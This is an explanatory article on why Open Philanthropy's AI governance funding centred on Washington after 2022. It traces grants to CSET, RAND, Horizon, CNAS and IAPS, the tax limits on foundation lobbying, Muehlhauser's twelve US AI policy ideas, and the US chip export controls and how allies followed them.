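# Why Open Philanthropy concentrated its AI governance funding on Washington after 2022

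## What was Open Philanthropy, and how does a funder influence AI policy?

Open Philanthropy was a philanthropic adviser and funder based in San Francisco, and the largest charitable funder of work on catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence (AI). It has been called Coefficient Giving since November 2025. It took up AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists were interested in it, and from 2023 its policy grants, hiring and strategy in that field centred on the US federal government. It is not known to have publicly announced a decision to concentrate on Washington. Staff publicly explained some of their choices, though they may have left out some motives. Observers have inferred other reasons from the funder's behaviour and situation, and these inferences may be wrong.

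### Whose money it was

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched in 2007. In 2011 GiveWell opened a research arm for giving opportunities of any kind, and worked on it with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. The partners named the venture the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, and it separated from GiveWell in June 2017. In *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, Karnofsky (2017) explained why it became a limited liability company. A private foundation could have offered a tax deduction for its running costs, but a company gave staff more freedom to recommend gifts to recipients other than ordinary charities, including, in principle, political contributions. The company would employ staff but not make grants itself.

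"Open Philanthropy gave a grant" is therefore shorthand for its staff investigating and recommending a grant that another entity, most often Good Ventures, paid. According to Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Governance* page, Good Ventures had no employees and relied on Open Philanthropy's recommendations. Other payers included donor-advised funds (charitable accounts whose donors suggest where the money goes) and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which had a different tax status and more freedom to engage in politics.

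The adviser and its donors were less separate than the legal structure suggests. Tuna chaired the company's four-person board, and Moskovitz sat on it with Hassenfeld and Alexander Berger, who became chief executive. The couple could have steered AI policy grants themselves, but Tuna says they mostly deferred. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview, she recalled that she had cared most about global health, and that she came to feel the urgency of AI by watching its progress and trusting the colleagues closest to it. If her retrospective account is right, the reasons for the turn to Washington lie mainly with the staff, especially the AI Governance and Policy team under Luke Muehlhauser.

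The new name reflected a wider group of donors. When announcing it, Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had given more than $4 billion with Good Ventures. Other donors contributed just over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. The former programme areas became funds that any large donor could join. So one couple's fortune still paid for most of the work during the first two years of the Washington period.

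### From a grant to a federal policy

A foundation has no vote in Congress and no seat in an agency, but its money can still lead to a federal programme. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, Muehlhauser's 2020 account of the team's strategy, opens with a story about how this can happen.

In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and over 600 metric tons of fissile material on its territory. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on proliferation, for which Ash Carter and others wrote a report on controlling the arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged for them to present their findings to two senators, the Democrat Sam Nunn and the Republican Richard Lugar. Carter stayed afterwards to draft a bill with the senators' aides, and Nunn later recalled that building a consensus among senators took three or four weeks.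 The resulting Nunn-Lugar Act paid for former Soviet states to secure and dismantle their weapons. By 2013 the programme had accounted for 7,616 warheads and 926 intercontinental missiles.

This is an attractive model of success, but it may give foundations too much credit. Carter and William Perry write in a memoir, which Muehlhauser cites in his notes, that Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter came to brief them. The foundations may have sped up and improved a law that was already on its way. It is also a single case, chosen because it worked. Muehlhauser used it only as proof that governing a technology can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk. He said he was not suggesting that AI resembles loose warheads or that arms control for AI was urgent.

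Most of the steps in the story have counterparts in AI policy. Research usually comes first. A grant pays for analysts at a think tank, whose studies give officials facts and, sometimes, a proposal they can use when they need one. Muehlhauser listed studies of the semiconductor supply chain among the work he had found useful. The analysts then give briefings and testimony, which reach people who will never read the studies. Muehlhauser's list also included a series of AI seminars that the Wilson Center, a Washington research institution, ran for congressional staff, executive-branch staff and a few members of Congress.

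A funder can also help to supply the officials. "Personnel is policy" is a Washington commonplace, and it appears in TechCongress' *Written Testimony before the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress* (2021), in which the founder of a technology fellowship argued that Congress could not get the expertise it needed through its ordinary hiring. For federal agencies the main legal device is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the guidance of the federal personnel office, describes how it works:

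1. An agency certifies that an outside organisation is eligible. A nonprofit can qualify if one of its principal functions is to provide advice, research, education or similar services to governments or universities.
2. The person to be lent must have worked for that organisation for at least 90 days in a career position.
3. Agency, organisation and employee sign an agreement for up to two years, which the agency may extend by two more.
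4. The agency pays all, some or none of the cost.

The last provision matters to a philanthropist because, when the agency pays nothing, the home organisation pays the salary, and a grant to that organisation can in effect put an expert inside the government. But the agency's managers have to initiate the assignment, federal conflict-of-interest law binds the borrowed expert, and the expert may lead a project but may not appraise or reward federal employees. Congress takes its fellows through separate programmes. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists several dozen, including the Horizon Institute for Public Service's fellowship, under science and technology. Horizon applicants choose between the executive branch, Congress and a think tank, and need no previous policy experience, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and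 Launch your Tech Career in Federal Government* (2026).

Advocacy for a particular bill is the most direct route, and the one that US tax law obstructs. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung 2025), a guide for Congress, defines lobbying as trying to influence legislation, whether by contacting legislators or by urging the public to do so. A private foundation such as Good Ventures generally owes a 20% tax on whatever it spends on lobbying, and a further 100% if it fails to correct the expenditure in time. A public charity, the category to which most think tanks belong, may lobby so long as this is "no substantial part" of its activities. It may choose a numerical limit instead of that vague standard, though few do. Under the IRS scale in *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity that spends $10 million a year may spend $650,000 of it on lobbying ($225,000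 plus 5% of everything above $1.5 million), and no charity may spend more than $1 million. A social welfare organisation, known as a 501(c)(4) after its section of the tax code, may do nothing but lobby.

These limits leave a good deal of room. Under the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a foundation may give unrestricted money to a charity that lobbies a little, and owes no tax even if the charity later spends the grant on lobbying, provided that the grant was not earmarked for it. Nonpartisan research generally falls outside the definition of lobbying, as does testimony that a legislature has officially requested. The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* gives the example of a congressional committee that asks a foundation in writing how it runs its scholarships. The foundation may describe them and add its opinion of the scholarship bill under study without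 being taxed. The request must come from the committee as a body, and the answer must be open to all its members. Charities have even more freedom with the executive branch. Alliance for Justice, which advises nonprofits on these rules, notes that a charity's efforts to shape regulations, agency policies and executive orders do not count towards its lobbying limit.

A funder whose money sits mostly in a private foundation can therefore easily pay for research, advice, fellows and work with agencies, but it is harder for it to pay for a campaign behind a bill. Its grants would favor the first kind of work even if it knew exactly which laws it wanted, and in 2020 Open Philanthropy did not know that.

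### The strategy of 2020

Muehlhauser defined AI governance broadly, as the norms, policies, laws, processes, politics and institutions that will shape how AI affects society, including those inside companies. His team focused on transformative AI, by which he meant software that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had estimated at least a 10% chance that such systems would arrive within twenty years.

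Nobody can fund "a good outcome from transformative AI" directly. A funder needs intermediate goals, meaning nearer achievements that would make the good outcome likelier, and Muehlhauser could identify very few. Tighter regulation of AI in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might give the lead to states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Faster AI development might make politics more generous through economic growth, or it might leave too little time to prepare. Even if a funder could achieve these goals, it would not know whether doing so would help or harm. Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty" and said he had met it more often in AI governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other fields, such as technical research on AI alignment.

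He gave a worked example in a note to Open Philanthropy's post. Suppose that a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value is

(0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units,

or one unit for every $25,000. Now keep the 40% chance of success, but let a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm replace part of the chance of doing nothing:

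(0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units,

or one unit for every $50,000. The second grant is still twice as likely to help as to hurt, yet each dollar buys half as much. Open Philanthropy judged grants against a threshold of expected benefit per dollar, so a loss on that scale was often enough to rule a goal out. It practised what it called hits-based giving, which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few very large successes. As the example shows, that approach copes well with grants that come to nothing and badly with grants that backfire.

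Muehlhauser's calculation can be extended. If the possible harm is 200 units instead of 100, the second grant has an expected value of zero, even though it is still twice as likely to do good as harm. If the harm stays at 100 units but the funder could learn in advance which grants would do harm, it would decline those and raise the expected value from 20 units to 40. The knowledge would be worth 20 units, as much as the risky grant itself, and this is the case for funding research before funding efforts to pass laws.

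The team's priorities followed this logic fairly closely. It funded research into how AI might develop and which intermediate goals were worth pursuing, for instance at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University. It funded scholarships and career advice to bring able people into the field. It also paid for advice and training for governments, through the Wilson Center and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. The priorities also included advocacy, but only for the few goals that the team had come to trust, such as better methods for gaining confidence that an advanced AI system will work as intended.

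When it is unclear whether a policy would do good or harm, funding talent is safer than funding legislation, but only up to a point. People and institutions can respond to new evidence more easily than a statute can be changed. But a trained official will eventually favour one policy over another, and the funder then shares responsibility for the consequences without having chosen the policy. Muehlhauser granted that even the work he admired typically left some uncertainty about whether its effects would be good or bad. By building capacity, Open Philanthropy postponed the question of which policies were good and left much of the answer to others.

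### Where this left the team at the end of 2022

Open Philanthropy was already funding AI governance capacity in Washington before 2023. It listed 37 grants up to 2020 that it had made at least partly for their effect on AI governance, and classed 22 of them as almost wholly for that purpose. Nine of the 22 went to just four institutions in the capital: CSET, the Wilson Center, the Center for a New American Security and the Center for Strategic and International Studies. These counts don't reflect the size of the grants.

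In 2020 Muehlhauser had no concrete list of intermediate policy goals because his expectations about their effects were still changing. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, published in 2025, gives the same explanation for the early years. Because Open Philanthropy was so uncertain, it supported academic research, institutions that could investigate possible policies, and a supply of trained people. It also knowingly funded grantees who disagreed with one another about the risks and the remedies.

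Neither document dates from 2022, so the team's position at the end of that year has to be inferred from what came before and after. The inference is reasonably safe, since Muehlhauser did not publish even a tentative list of US policies he favoured until 2023. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, his team had grantees in Washington who knew how to brief Senate staff, but there were very few laws it was confident Congress should pass.

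## Did the money move to Washington after 2022?

Most of the traceable AI policy money before 2023 already went to Washington, nearly all of it to one research centre. After 2022 the money spread to more institutions, several of which train people for government jobs or place them in those jobs. The total may also have risen, depending on how one dates grants that pay out over several years.

### One large grantee

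The research centre was CSET at Georgetown. It received $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). The other early awards were far smaller. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* (2022) lists $2,869,940 for a group of fellows that January, and Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security* lists $5,149,398 over three years, starting in July 2022, for that think tank's work on AI policy (CNAS, for short). In millions of dollars, the four awards add up to

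55.0 + 42.0 + 2.9 + 5.1 = 105.0,

and CSET's $97 million is 92% of the total.

CSET also explains why counting grants gives a different impression from counting dollars. The early programme was fairly dispersed by number of grants. Of the 22 that Muehlhauser classed as almost wholly for AI governance, ten (45%) went to organisations in Washington, counting one to WestExec, an advisory firm. Most of the others went to individuals and universities, including Oxford, Yale, Stanford and MIT. Open Philanthropy warned in 2020 that its annual spending in the field fluctuated greatly with staff time and the opportunities that turned up. CSET, a new research centre that could absorb $55 million, was an unusually large opportunity, and one or two grants of that size can determine the result of any comparison between periods.

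The fellowship was a small expense, but it shows that Open Philanthropy was paying to put people into government before ChatGPT appeared. Five of the 15 fellows went to federal offices: Senator Martin Heinrich's, a Senate Commerce subcommittee, the Pentagon's policy office, the health department and the federal cybersecurity agency. The other ten went to think tanks and similar organisations. Two of those ten worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in Baltimore, so part of the money paid for biosecurity work outside Washington.

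### Several grantees from 2023

RAND, a large policy research organisation, became the most frequent recipient. In 2020 it had received a small grant for one researcher's work on AI. In April 2023 it received $5.5 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny. Politico said the grant was for research on potential risks from advanced AI. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2023) describes it more broadly, as support for a technology policy training programme and a fund for research that policymakers need. Politico reported that a second gift, of $10 million in May, was for biosecurity.

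A third gift followed in October 2023. It was worth $10.5 million, and Matheny divided it among the training programme, the research fund, RAND's graduate school and a new centre for the study of China, according to Good Ventures. RAND then received $2.5 million in April 2024, $6 million that August for its Technology and Security Policy Center, and $2.5 million in May 2025. Without the biosecurity gift, the five awards come to

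5.5 + 10.5 + 2.5 + 6.0 + 2.5 = 27.0 million dollars.

That is a minimum, because Open Philanthropy also mentions support in July 2024 without giving its size alongside the August gift.

The fellowship programme grew too. Its organisers began as consultants to Open Philanthropy, then set up the Horizon Institute for Public Service to run it. In October 2023 a spokesman for the funder would not tell Politico how much it had spent on Horizon fellows since the first $3 million or so, because the number was still "in flux". Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, puts Good Ventures' 2023 payment to Horizon at $11,837,990. This is about four times the sum for the 2022 fellowship, though the payment was for general support and may cover more than one group of fellows.

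Two think tanks account for most of the remaining money. CNAS received a renewal in June 2025, which Good Ventures puts at $8,324,325 over three years. That averages $2.8 million a year, about 60% more than the $1.7 million a year under the 2022 award. Funding grew much faster for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which works on AI standards and the governance of computing power, as well as international governance. In 2024 it received $2,916,898 and then $828,049 for salaries and running costs. In 2025 it received a two-year award of $11,510,081, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, a page in an online copy of the grants database. The three awards total $15.3 million.

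### Two ways of counting Washington

A grant can count as Washington money if the recipient has its headquarters there or if the work is aimed at the federal government. For the early awards, it makes almost no difference which definition is used, because CSET and CNAS are in the capital and write for federal officials, and the fellowship was set up to serve them.

Classifying grants by the recipient's headquarters makes a great deal of difference for the later awards, because RAND is based in Santa Monica, California. That rule would put $27 million of federal policy work in California. Politico could still reasonably call RAND a Washington think tank, since it has a large office beside the capital and federal agencies are its traditional clients. The rule would also count an early grant to George Mason University, in the Virginia suburbs, as Washington money, though it funded research by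 the economist Robin Hanson on how AI might develop and had little to do with influencing Congress.

The awards aimed at US federal policy after 2022 were, in millions of dollars,

27.0 (RAND) + 11.8 (Horizon) + 8.3 (CNAS) + 15.3 (IAPS) = 62.4.

Grants for work directed mainly at other governments or at international bodies came to $6.7 million, about a ninth of the federal total. The Simon Institute, which works with the United Nations from Geneva, received $1,461,194, and the Safe AI Forum, which brings together scientists from China and the West, received $1,167,513, according to Open Philanthropy. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), by then independent of Oxford, received $600,000 in November 2024, followed by $2,995,207 and $441,613, both of which Longterm Wiki dates to February 2025.

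Even $6.7 million is probably too high, since GovAI does not work only on governments outside the United States. In its 2025 annual report, GovAI said it had hosted groups in both Washington and London for the first time. Without GovAI, the total is $2.6 million.

The denominator for each share should also include work aimed at no government in particular, but it is unclear how much of the funding for one large grantee in each period to count. Before 2023, that grantee is OpenAI, which received $30 million from Open Philanthropy in 2017. Muehlhauser estimated that between 35% and 90% of this, or $10.5 million to $27 million, supported AI governance rather than technical research. After 2022, it is Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI and a grantee of Muehlhauser's team. In 2026 Epoch received a renewal of $68 million over three years, more than double its support over the previous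 four, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, so the earlier support was below $34 million. The lower end of each range in the table below includes as much of these grants as possible in the denominator.

| | Before 2023 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at US federal policy | $105.0m | $62.4m |
| Of which, recipient has its headquarters in Washington | $105.0m | $35.4m |
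| Other AI governance grants | $10.5m–27.0m | $6.7m–40.7m |
| Washington share by target government | 80–91% | 61–90% |
| Washington share by headquarters | 80–91% | 34–51% |

The upper figure for the later period is 90% when funding is classified by target government (62.4 ÷ [62.4 + 6.7]). When funding is classified by headquarters, the figure is 51% (35.4 ÷ 69.1) if IAPS counts as a Washington organisation and 29% if it does not.

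Neither rule shows Washington's share rising. When grants are classified by the government they target, the share was high before 2023 and may have stayed level or fallen since. When they are classified by the recipient's headquarters, it fell, mainly because RAND is officially based in California. All these shares are probably too high, because the large Washington awards are much easier to trace than the scores of smaller grants to academics and individuals. The early figures in particular omit the Oxford research and the scholarships on Muehlhauser's list. Including them would lower the early share, but they would have to total tens of millions of dollars to turn a flat trend into a steep rise.

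### How firm are the totals?

The date of an award is the date of a decision, and the recipient may not see all the money for years. Good Ventures paid CSET $17.9 million in 2023, according to Grantable, although CSET's last award in the list dates from 2021. The payment was probably an instalment of that award. By award date, federal policy grants averaged $26 million a year from 2019 to 2022 and $21 million a year from 2023 to 2025. Moving just this one payment into the later period changes the averages to

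(105.0 − 17.9) ÷ 4 = 21.8 and (62.4 + 17.9) ÷ 3 = 26.8 million dollars a year.

A fall of about a fifth has become a rise of about a quarter. Award dates are better for studying when the funder made its choices, while payment dates are better for judging how much grantees had to spend in a given year. Any list that includes Horizon's payment mixes the two, so it cannot show whether the total rose or fell by a few million dollars.

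Grant amounts can also change after the award. In April 2024, Good Ventures updated the figure for the July 2022 grant to CNAS. If the update was an increase, part of the $5.1 million was decided well after ChatGPT's release but is still counted as early money.

A grant's purpose is harder to determine than its size. IAPS received general support in 2025, which it could spend on either international governance or federal policy. RAND's gifts came with even fewer conditions, and neither its graduate school nor its China centre works only on AI. If only half of the October 2023 and May 2025 gifts went to AI policy, RAND's total would fall from $27 million to $20.5 million, but the Washington share by target government would barely change, from 90% to 89%. Adding the $10 million biosecurity gift would raise the share to 92%.

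The uncertainty about IAPS is more serious. If half of its money was for work on other governments or international bodies, the upper estimate drops from 90% to 79%.

The largest gap in the public database is money from other donors. Chief executive Berger wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) that the database generally left out funding from anyone but Good Ventures. Other donors supplied about 15% of what Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024, and he called the database an "increasingly inaccurate" picture of its work. Their share rose to roughly a fifth in 2025, when the total passed $1 billion, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). These figures cover all causes, including global health, and don't show how much of the missing money went to AI policy.

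The database is unlikely to be a random sample, and it is probably least complete for the grants most directly concerned with Congress. Private foundations are taxed on their lobbying, so Open Philanthropy had good reason to turn to its Action Fund or another donor when it wanted to support a campaign for a bill.

Such money can be hard to trace. In 2024, for example, Horizon received $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, both of which manage donor-advised funds, according to Grantable. The total of $10.9 million is close to what Good Ventures had paid the year before. The filings identify the two charities but not the donors who suggested the grants, so they do not show whether Open Philanthropy recommended either one. The National Philanthropic Trust also listed the purpose of its grant as "health", although Horizon runs a technology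 fellowship.

Copies of the database introduce further errors. Longterm Wiki dates a $441,613 grant to GovAI to February 2025 but describes it as a follow-up to support from December 2021. The date is probably wrong, since GovAI received other grants in between, but the sum is too small to matter here.

### Was there a surge in 2023?

Press coverage in the autumn of 2023 did much to create the idea that money had suddenly rushed into Washington. Politico described a "sprawling web" of fellows and think tanks financed by Open Philanthropy, and reported in detail where the fellows worked. But of the roughly $115 million it listed for CSET, RAND and the fellowship, about $100 million, or 87%, was awarded before 2023. That total excludes grants for which the article gave no amounts. The article documented a network that had taken years to build and became conspicuous once Congress became interested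 in AI.

Open Philanthropy's own account also places the growth before 2023. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) reports that its grantmaking on catastrophic risks, which covers biosecurity as well as AI, grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022. Of 2023, Berger wrote that this grantmaking "hasn't increased much yet" and that the year's expansion was "more about staffing than funding". Open Philanthropy aimed to roughly double this spending over the next few years if it found good enough opportunities.

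Berger was well placed to know the totals, and someone writing a progress report is more likely to exaggerate growth than to understate it. But he was also answering suggestions that Open Philanthropy had undue influence over AI policy, which could have given him a reason to play growth down. His figure for the earlier growth probably counts money as it was paid out, or leaves out some large awards. If he had counted whole awards in the year they were made, CSET's $55 million alone would imply more than $385 million for catastrophic risks in 2022, about half of what Open Philanthropy was giving per year when he wrote.

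A flat total can still conceal a change in what it pays for. Here are the federal policy awards year by year:

| Year | Traceable awards | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $55.0m | CSET |
| 2021 | $42.0m | CSET |
| 2022 | $8.0m | CNAS, technology policy fellowship |
| 2023 | $27.8m | Horizon, RAND |
| 2024 | $12.2m | RAND, IAPS |
| 2025 | $22.3m | IAPS, CNAS, RAND |

Open Philanthropy's federal policy grants more than tripled from 2022 to 2023, while its total spending on catastrophic risks hardly grew. Measured from 2021, however, federal policy grants declined. The low figure for 2024 may partly reflect missing data, since it includes nothing for Horizon, whose large grants that year came through the donor-advised funds.

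The change is clearest when CSET is excluded. Other federal policy awards totaled $8 million through 2022 and $62.4 million over the next three years, nearly eight times as much. This somewhat overstates the growth, because the early figure omits grants to the Wilson Center and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, grants for earlier work at CNAS, and a $246,564 Georgetown fellowship. But several of those were small, and it would take many grants of that size to close a gap of more than $50 million.

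After 2022, Open Philanthropy's funding changed more in the kind of work it supported than in its location. The mix shifted from studying what the government might do towards supplying people and proposals to a government that was preparing to act. Nine-tenths of the early money went to a university centre that produced analysis. Later awards funded training in technology policy at RAND, fellows in congressional offices and agencies through Horizon, and work at IAPS on particular instruments such as standards and controls on computing power. The change was not sharp, since Open Philanthropy had already funded fellows in early 2022 and gave CNAS money for the same stated purpose in 2022 and 2025. The grant descriptions also don't prove why the staff chose the grants.

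Once the funder began to expand in earnest, technical safety research received more of the new AI money than Washington did. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, an outside count from October 2024 that sorted grants into policy and non-policy mostly by their names, found $28 million for technical safety research so far that year. Coefficient Giving put the full-year figure at $46 million and the 2025 figure at $157 million. Traceable federal policy awards grew more slowly over the same two years, from $12.2 million to $22.3 million.

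By the autumn of 2026, Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion that year to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. It had committed $352 million in August alone, over three times CSET's two large awards combined. Coefficient Giving had also recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington.

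## Why did the location of AI companies and chips point to Washington?

Muehlhauser (2023) gave the clearest public reason from anyone at Open Philanthropy for looking first to the US government. *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* lists policies that he had come to think would improve the odds of a good outcome from transformative AI. In a footnote, he wrote that most of them would probably be worth adopting elsewhere too, but that the United States was a good place to start. He called it "plausibly the most important jurisdiction anyway" because the leading companies were there and many other countries sometimes followed it. He added that he knew much less about policymaking abroad.

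The post is weaker evidence of Open Philanthropy's reasoning than it appears. Muehlhauser wrote in his own name, warned that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny, and said that the list shouldn't convince anyone. He was also discussing where to make laws, rather than where to make grants. The most important jurisdiction may be a bad place to give more money if its politicians won't listen or other donors already fund the work. Still, Muehlhauser led the team that chose the grants, and his belief that US policy mattered most almost certainly influenced his choices.

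He was also still unsure, as in 2020, whether some policies would do good or harm. A year before the post, he had weakly favoured American subsidies for chip factories and AI research. By April 2023 he weakly expected them to do more harm than good, since they would probably bring transformative AI sooner. He therefore did not argue for extending the American lead, which matters to his list because it gives one government the means to regulate.

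The footnote mentions companies but not chips. It is fairly safe to infer that chips also drew him to Washington, since three of the twelve ideas concern chips or the data centres that house them, and a longer note discusses export controls on hardware.

### Which ideas needed a national government?

The twelve ideas call for quite different powers, and the federal government holds only some of them exclusively.

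| Power needed | Muehlhauser's ideas | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Export law | Control exports of frontier models and restrict some online access to them | National governments |
| Control of chips and data centres | Require security features on advanced chips; track the chips and license large clusters of them; create ways to shut clusters down quickly | National governments for chips that cross borders; states as well for data centres on their territory |
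| Licensing | License the development of frontier models | Any government with authority over the developer |
| Testing and security rules | Require safety tests, strict information security and incident reports | The same governments, and to some extent those of large markets |
| Liability and competition law | Clarify developers' liability for harm; let them cooperate on safety without breaching antitrust law | States or Congress for liability; the federal government for federal antitrust law |
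| Research money | Fund selected kinds of safety research; fund defensive information security | Any government, or a foundation |

Four ideas needed a national government, at least in practice. A state cannot run an export-control system or exempt companies from federal antitrust law. It could require security features on chips sold within its borders, but buyers elsewhere would get chips without them. It also has no way to track a chip from a factory in Taiwan to a warehouse in Malaysia.

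The other eight ideas could have been pursued outside Washington. American courts decide most injury claims under state law, so a state legislature could clarify the liability of AI developers. The European Union's AI Act already covers incident reporting, although its definition of a serious incident predates its sections on AI models and fits them badly, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Open Philanthropy itself funded safety research. Some of the ideas might not have needed a government at all. One reader of Lizka's (2023) forum repost of the list, *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy (Luke Muehlhauser)*, suggested that an informal agreement among the few leading laboratories could achieve much the same as a national law.

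But a count of four against eight understates the federal case, because the ideas depend on one another. Muehlhauser wrote that security requirements would be hard to apply unless the government knew who was developing frontier models. A developer could also escape the rest of the system by training on undeclared computers, unless someone tracked the chips. A state could pass a testing law on its own, but it would need federal help to find a company that was trying to evade it.

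### How US law reaches chips made abroad

Making advanced AI chips involves companies in several countries. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design many of the best chips. Most chip design software comes from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, which all have most of their staff in the United States. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the chips. Its factories depend on machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns. The chips also need fast memory, and the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung held 91% of the market for it in 2023, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*.

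Each of these stages is a compute chokepoint: so few firms control it that a government can regulate it. The United States holds several of these chokepoints, but not the whole chain. American suppliers account for 41% of the value added in chipmaking equipment, and Europe and Japan for 24% each, according to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

The foreign direct product rule lets the US government apply export controls to an object made abroad if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or of equipment that is itself such a product. Suppose a Chinese company designs a powerful AI chip and orders it from a factory in Taiwan. Neither company is American, and the chip never enters the United States. But the designers probably used American software, and the factory certainly uses American machines, so the factory needs a US licence to deliver the chip. If it delivers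 without one, it risks losing access to the machines, spare parts and visiting engineers its business depends on.

The Commerce Department had tried this on one company in 2020, when it cut Huawei off from foreign factories that used American technology. The restrictions forced Huawei's chip design subsidiary out of the market for several years, according to CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies.)

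On October 7, 2022 the department applied the method to a whole country. Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the department's official summary, lists new controls on advanced chips, on supplies for supercomputers and chip factories in China, and on more products made abroad. The measures fit together because each one blocks a way around another:

1. Sellers needed a licence to send China any chip that could perform at least 300 trillion operations per second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Officials told them to expect a refusal. The second condition spared chips for game consoles, which work alone, and caught those that data centres link by the thousand to train AI.
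2. China might then design its own chips, so the rules barred factories anywhere in the world from making high-end Chinese designs with American software or equipment.
3. China might build the chips at home, so the rules restricted equipment for making logic chips at about 16 nanometres or below, along with advanced memory.
4. China might build the equipment as well, so the rules restricted the American components that it would need.

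Muehlhauser left these controls off his list and saw both advantages and drawbacks in them. He valued the equipment controls because they helped preserve a single world supply chain, to which governments could later attach safety measures. If the same few firms make every advanced chip, a security feature that the US government requires of them will reach data centres everywhere. But some of the world's computing power will lack that feature if China has its own supply chain, possibly including the part that most needs watching.

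The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* that such features sounded like a "complete surveillance society" for computers and would drive a lot of activity underground. The first complaint is about whether a government should have this power at all, and the second is about whether the power would last, since buyers who resent the rules have a reason to look for other suppliers.

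The export controls have a mixed record. Nvidia soon designed two chips for China that exchanged data at 400 and 300 gigabytes per second, under the limit of 600, and sold them legally until the Commerce Department dropped that test in October 2023. Allen and Goldston (2025) point out in *U.S. Allies' Export Controls* that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the slower chip. Because DeepSeek was still relying on an American chip, R1 is better evidence that officials set one threshold badly than that the controls failed, though observers often cite it as proof of failure.

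Other gaps in the controls were harder to close. CSIS describes smuggling operations with single orders of more than $100 million. In September 2023 Huawei was selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor, much more advanced than the controls were meant to let Chinese factories make. SMIC, which made the processor, had no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it used older deep ultraviolet ones and built up each fine pattern from several coarser exposures.

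Even so, American firms kept a very strong position in chips. American Action Forum reports that in the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia chips supplied 67% of the world's AI computing capacity, Google chips 18% and Amazon chips 11%, for a total of 96%. Huawei's share was small but growing. The forum expects export controls to slow China without stopping it, as Western controls did to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War.

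### Did other countries follow?

Muehlhauser thought that AI would need global regulation, but he had not seen a proposal for a treaty or an international body that he expected to be both feasible and effective. He guessed that the United States could adopt one good policy and then persuade other influential countries to join, much as it had done with the October 2022 controls.

The US government did need its allies to join. Soon after the controls took effect, an American official told Reuters that they would lose effectiveness if other countries stayed out. CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) describes a choice between acting alone immediately and taking longer to persuade allies to join. The Biden administration imposed the controls first and negotiated with allies afterwards.

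Japan and the Netherlands both followed within a year:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | The United States announces its controls |
| March 8, 2023 | The Dutch government tells parliament that it will restrict advanced chipmaking equipment |
| April 17, 2023 | Muehlhauser publishes his list |
| July 23, 2023 | Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment take effect |
| September 1, 2023 | The Dutch controls take effect |
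| September 7, 2024 | The Netherlands extends them to more types of equipment |

Neither ally's rules were in force when Muehlhauser cited them as a success, but both later took effect, Japan's about nine and a half months after the American controls and the Netherlands' after nearly eleven. The Dutch order covered deep ultraviolet machines, the kind SMIC used to make Huawei's processor. But Huawei's phone was on sale the month the order took effect, so SMIC must have had its machines already. CSIS had noticed in 2022 that Chinese firms were buying equipment far faster than the market could explain.

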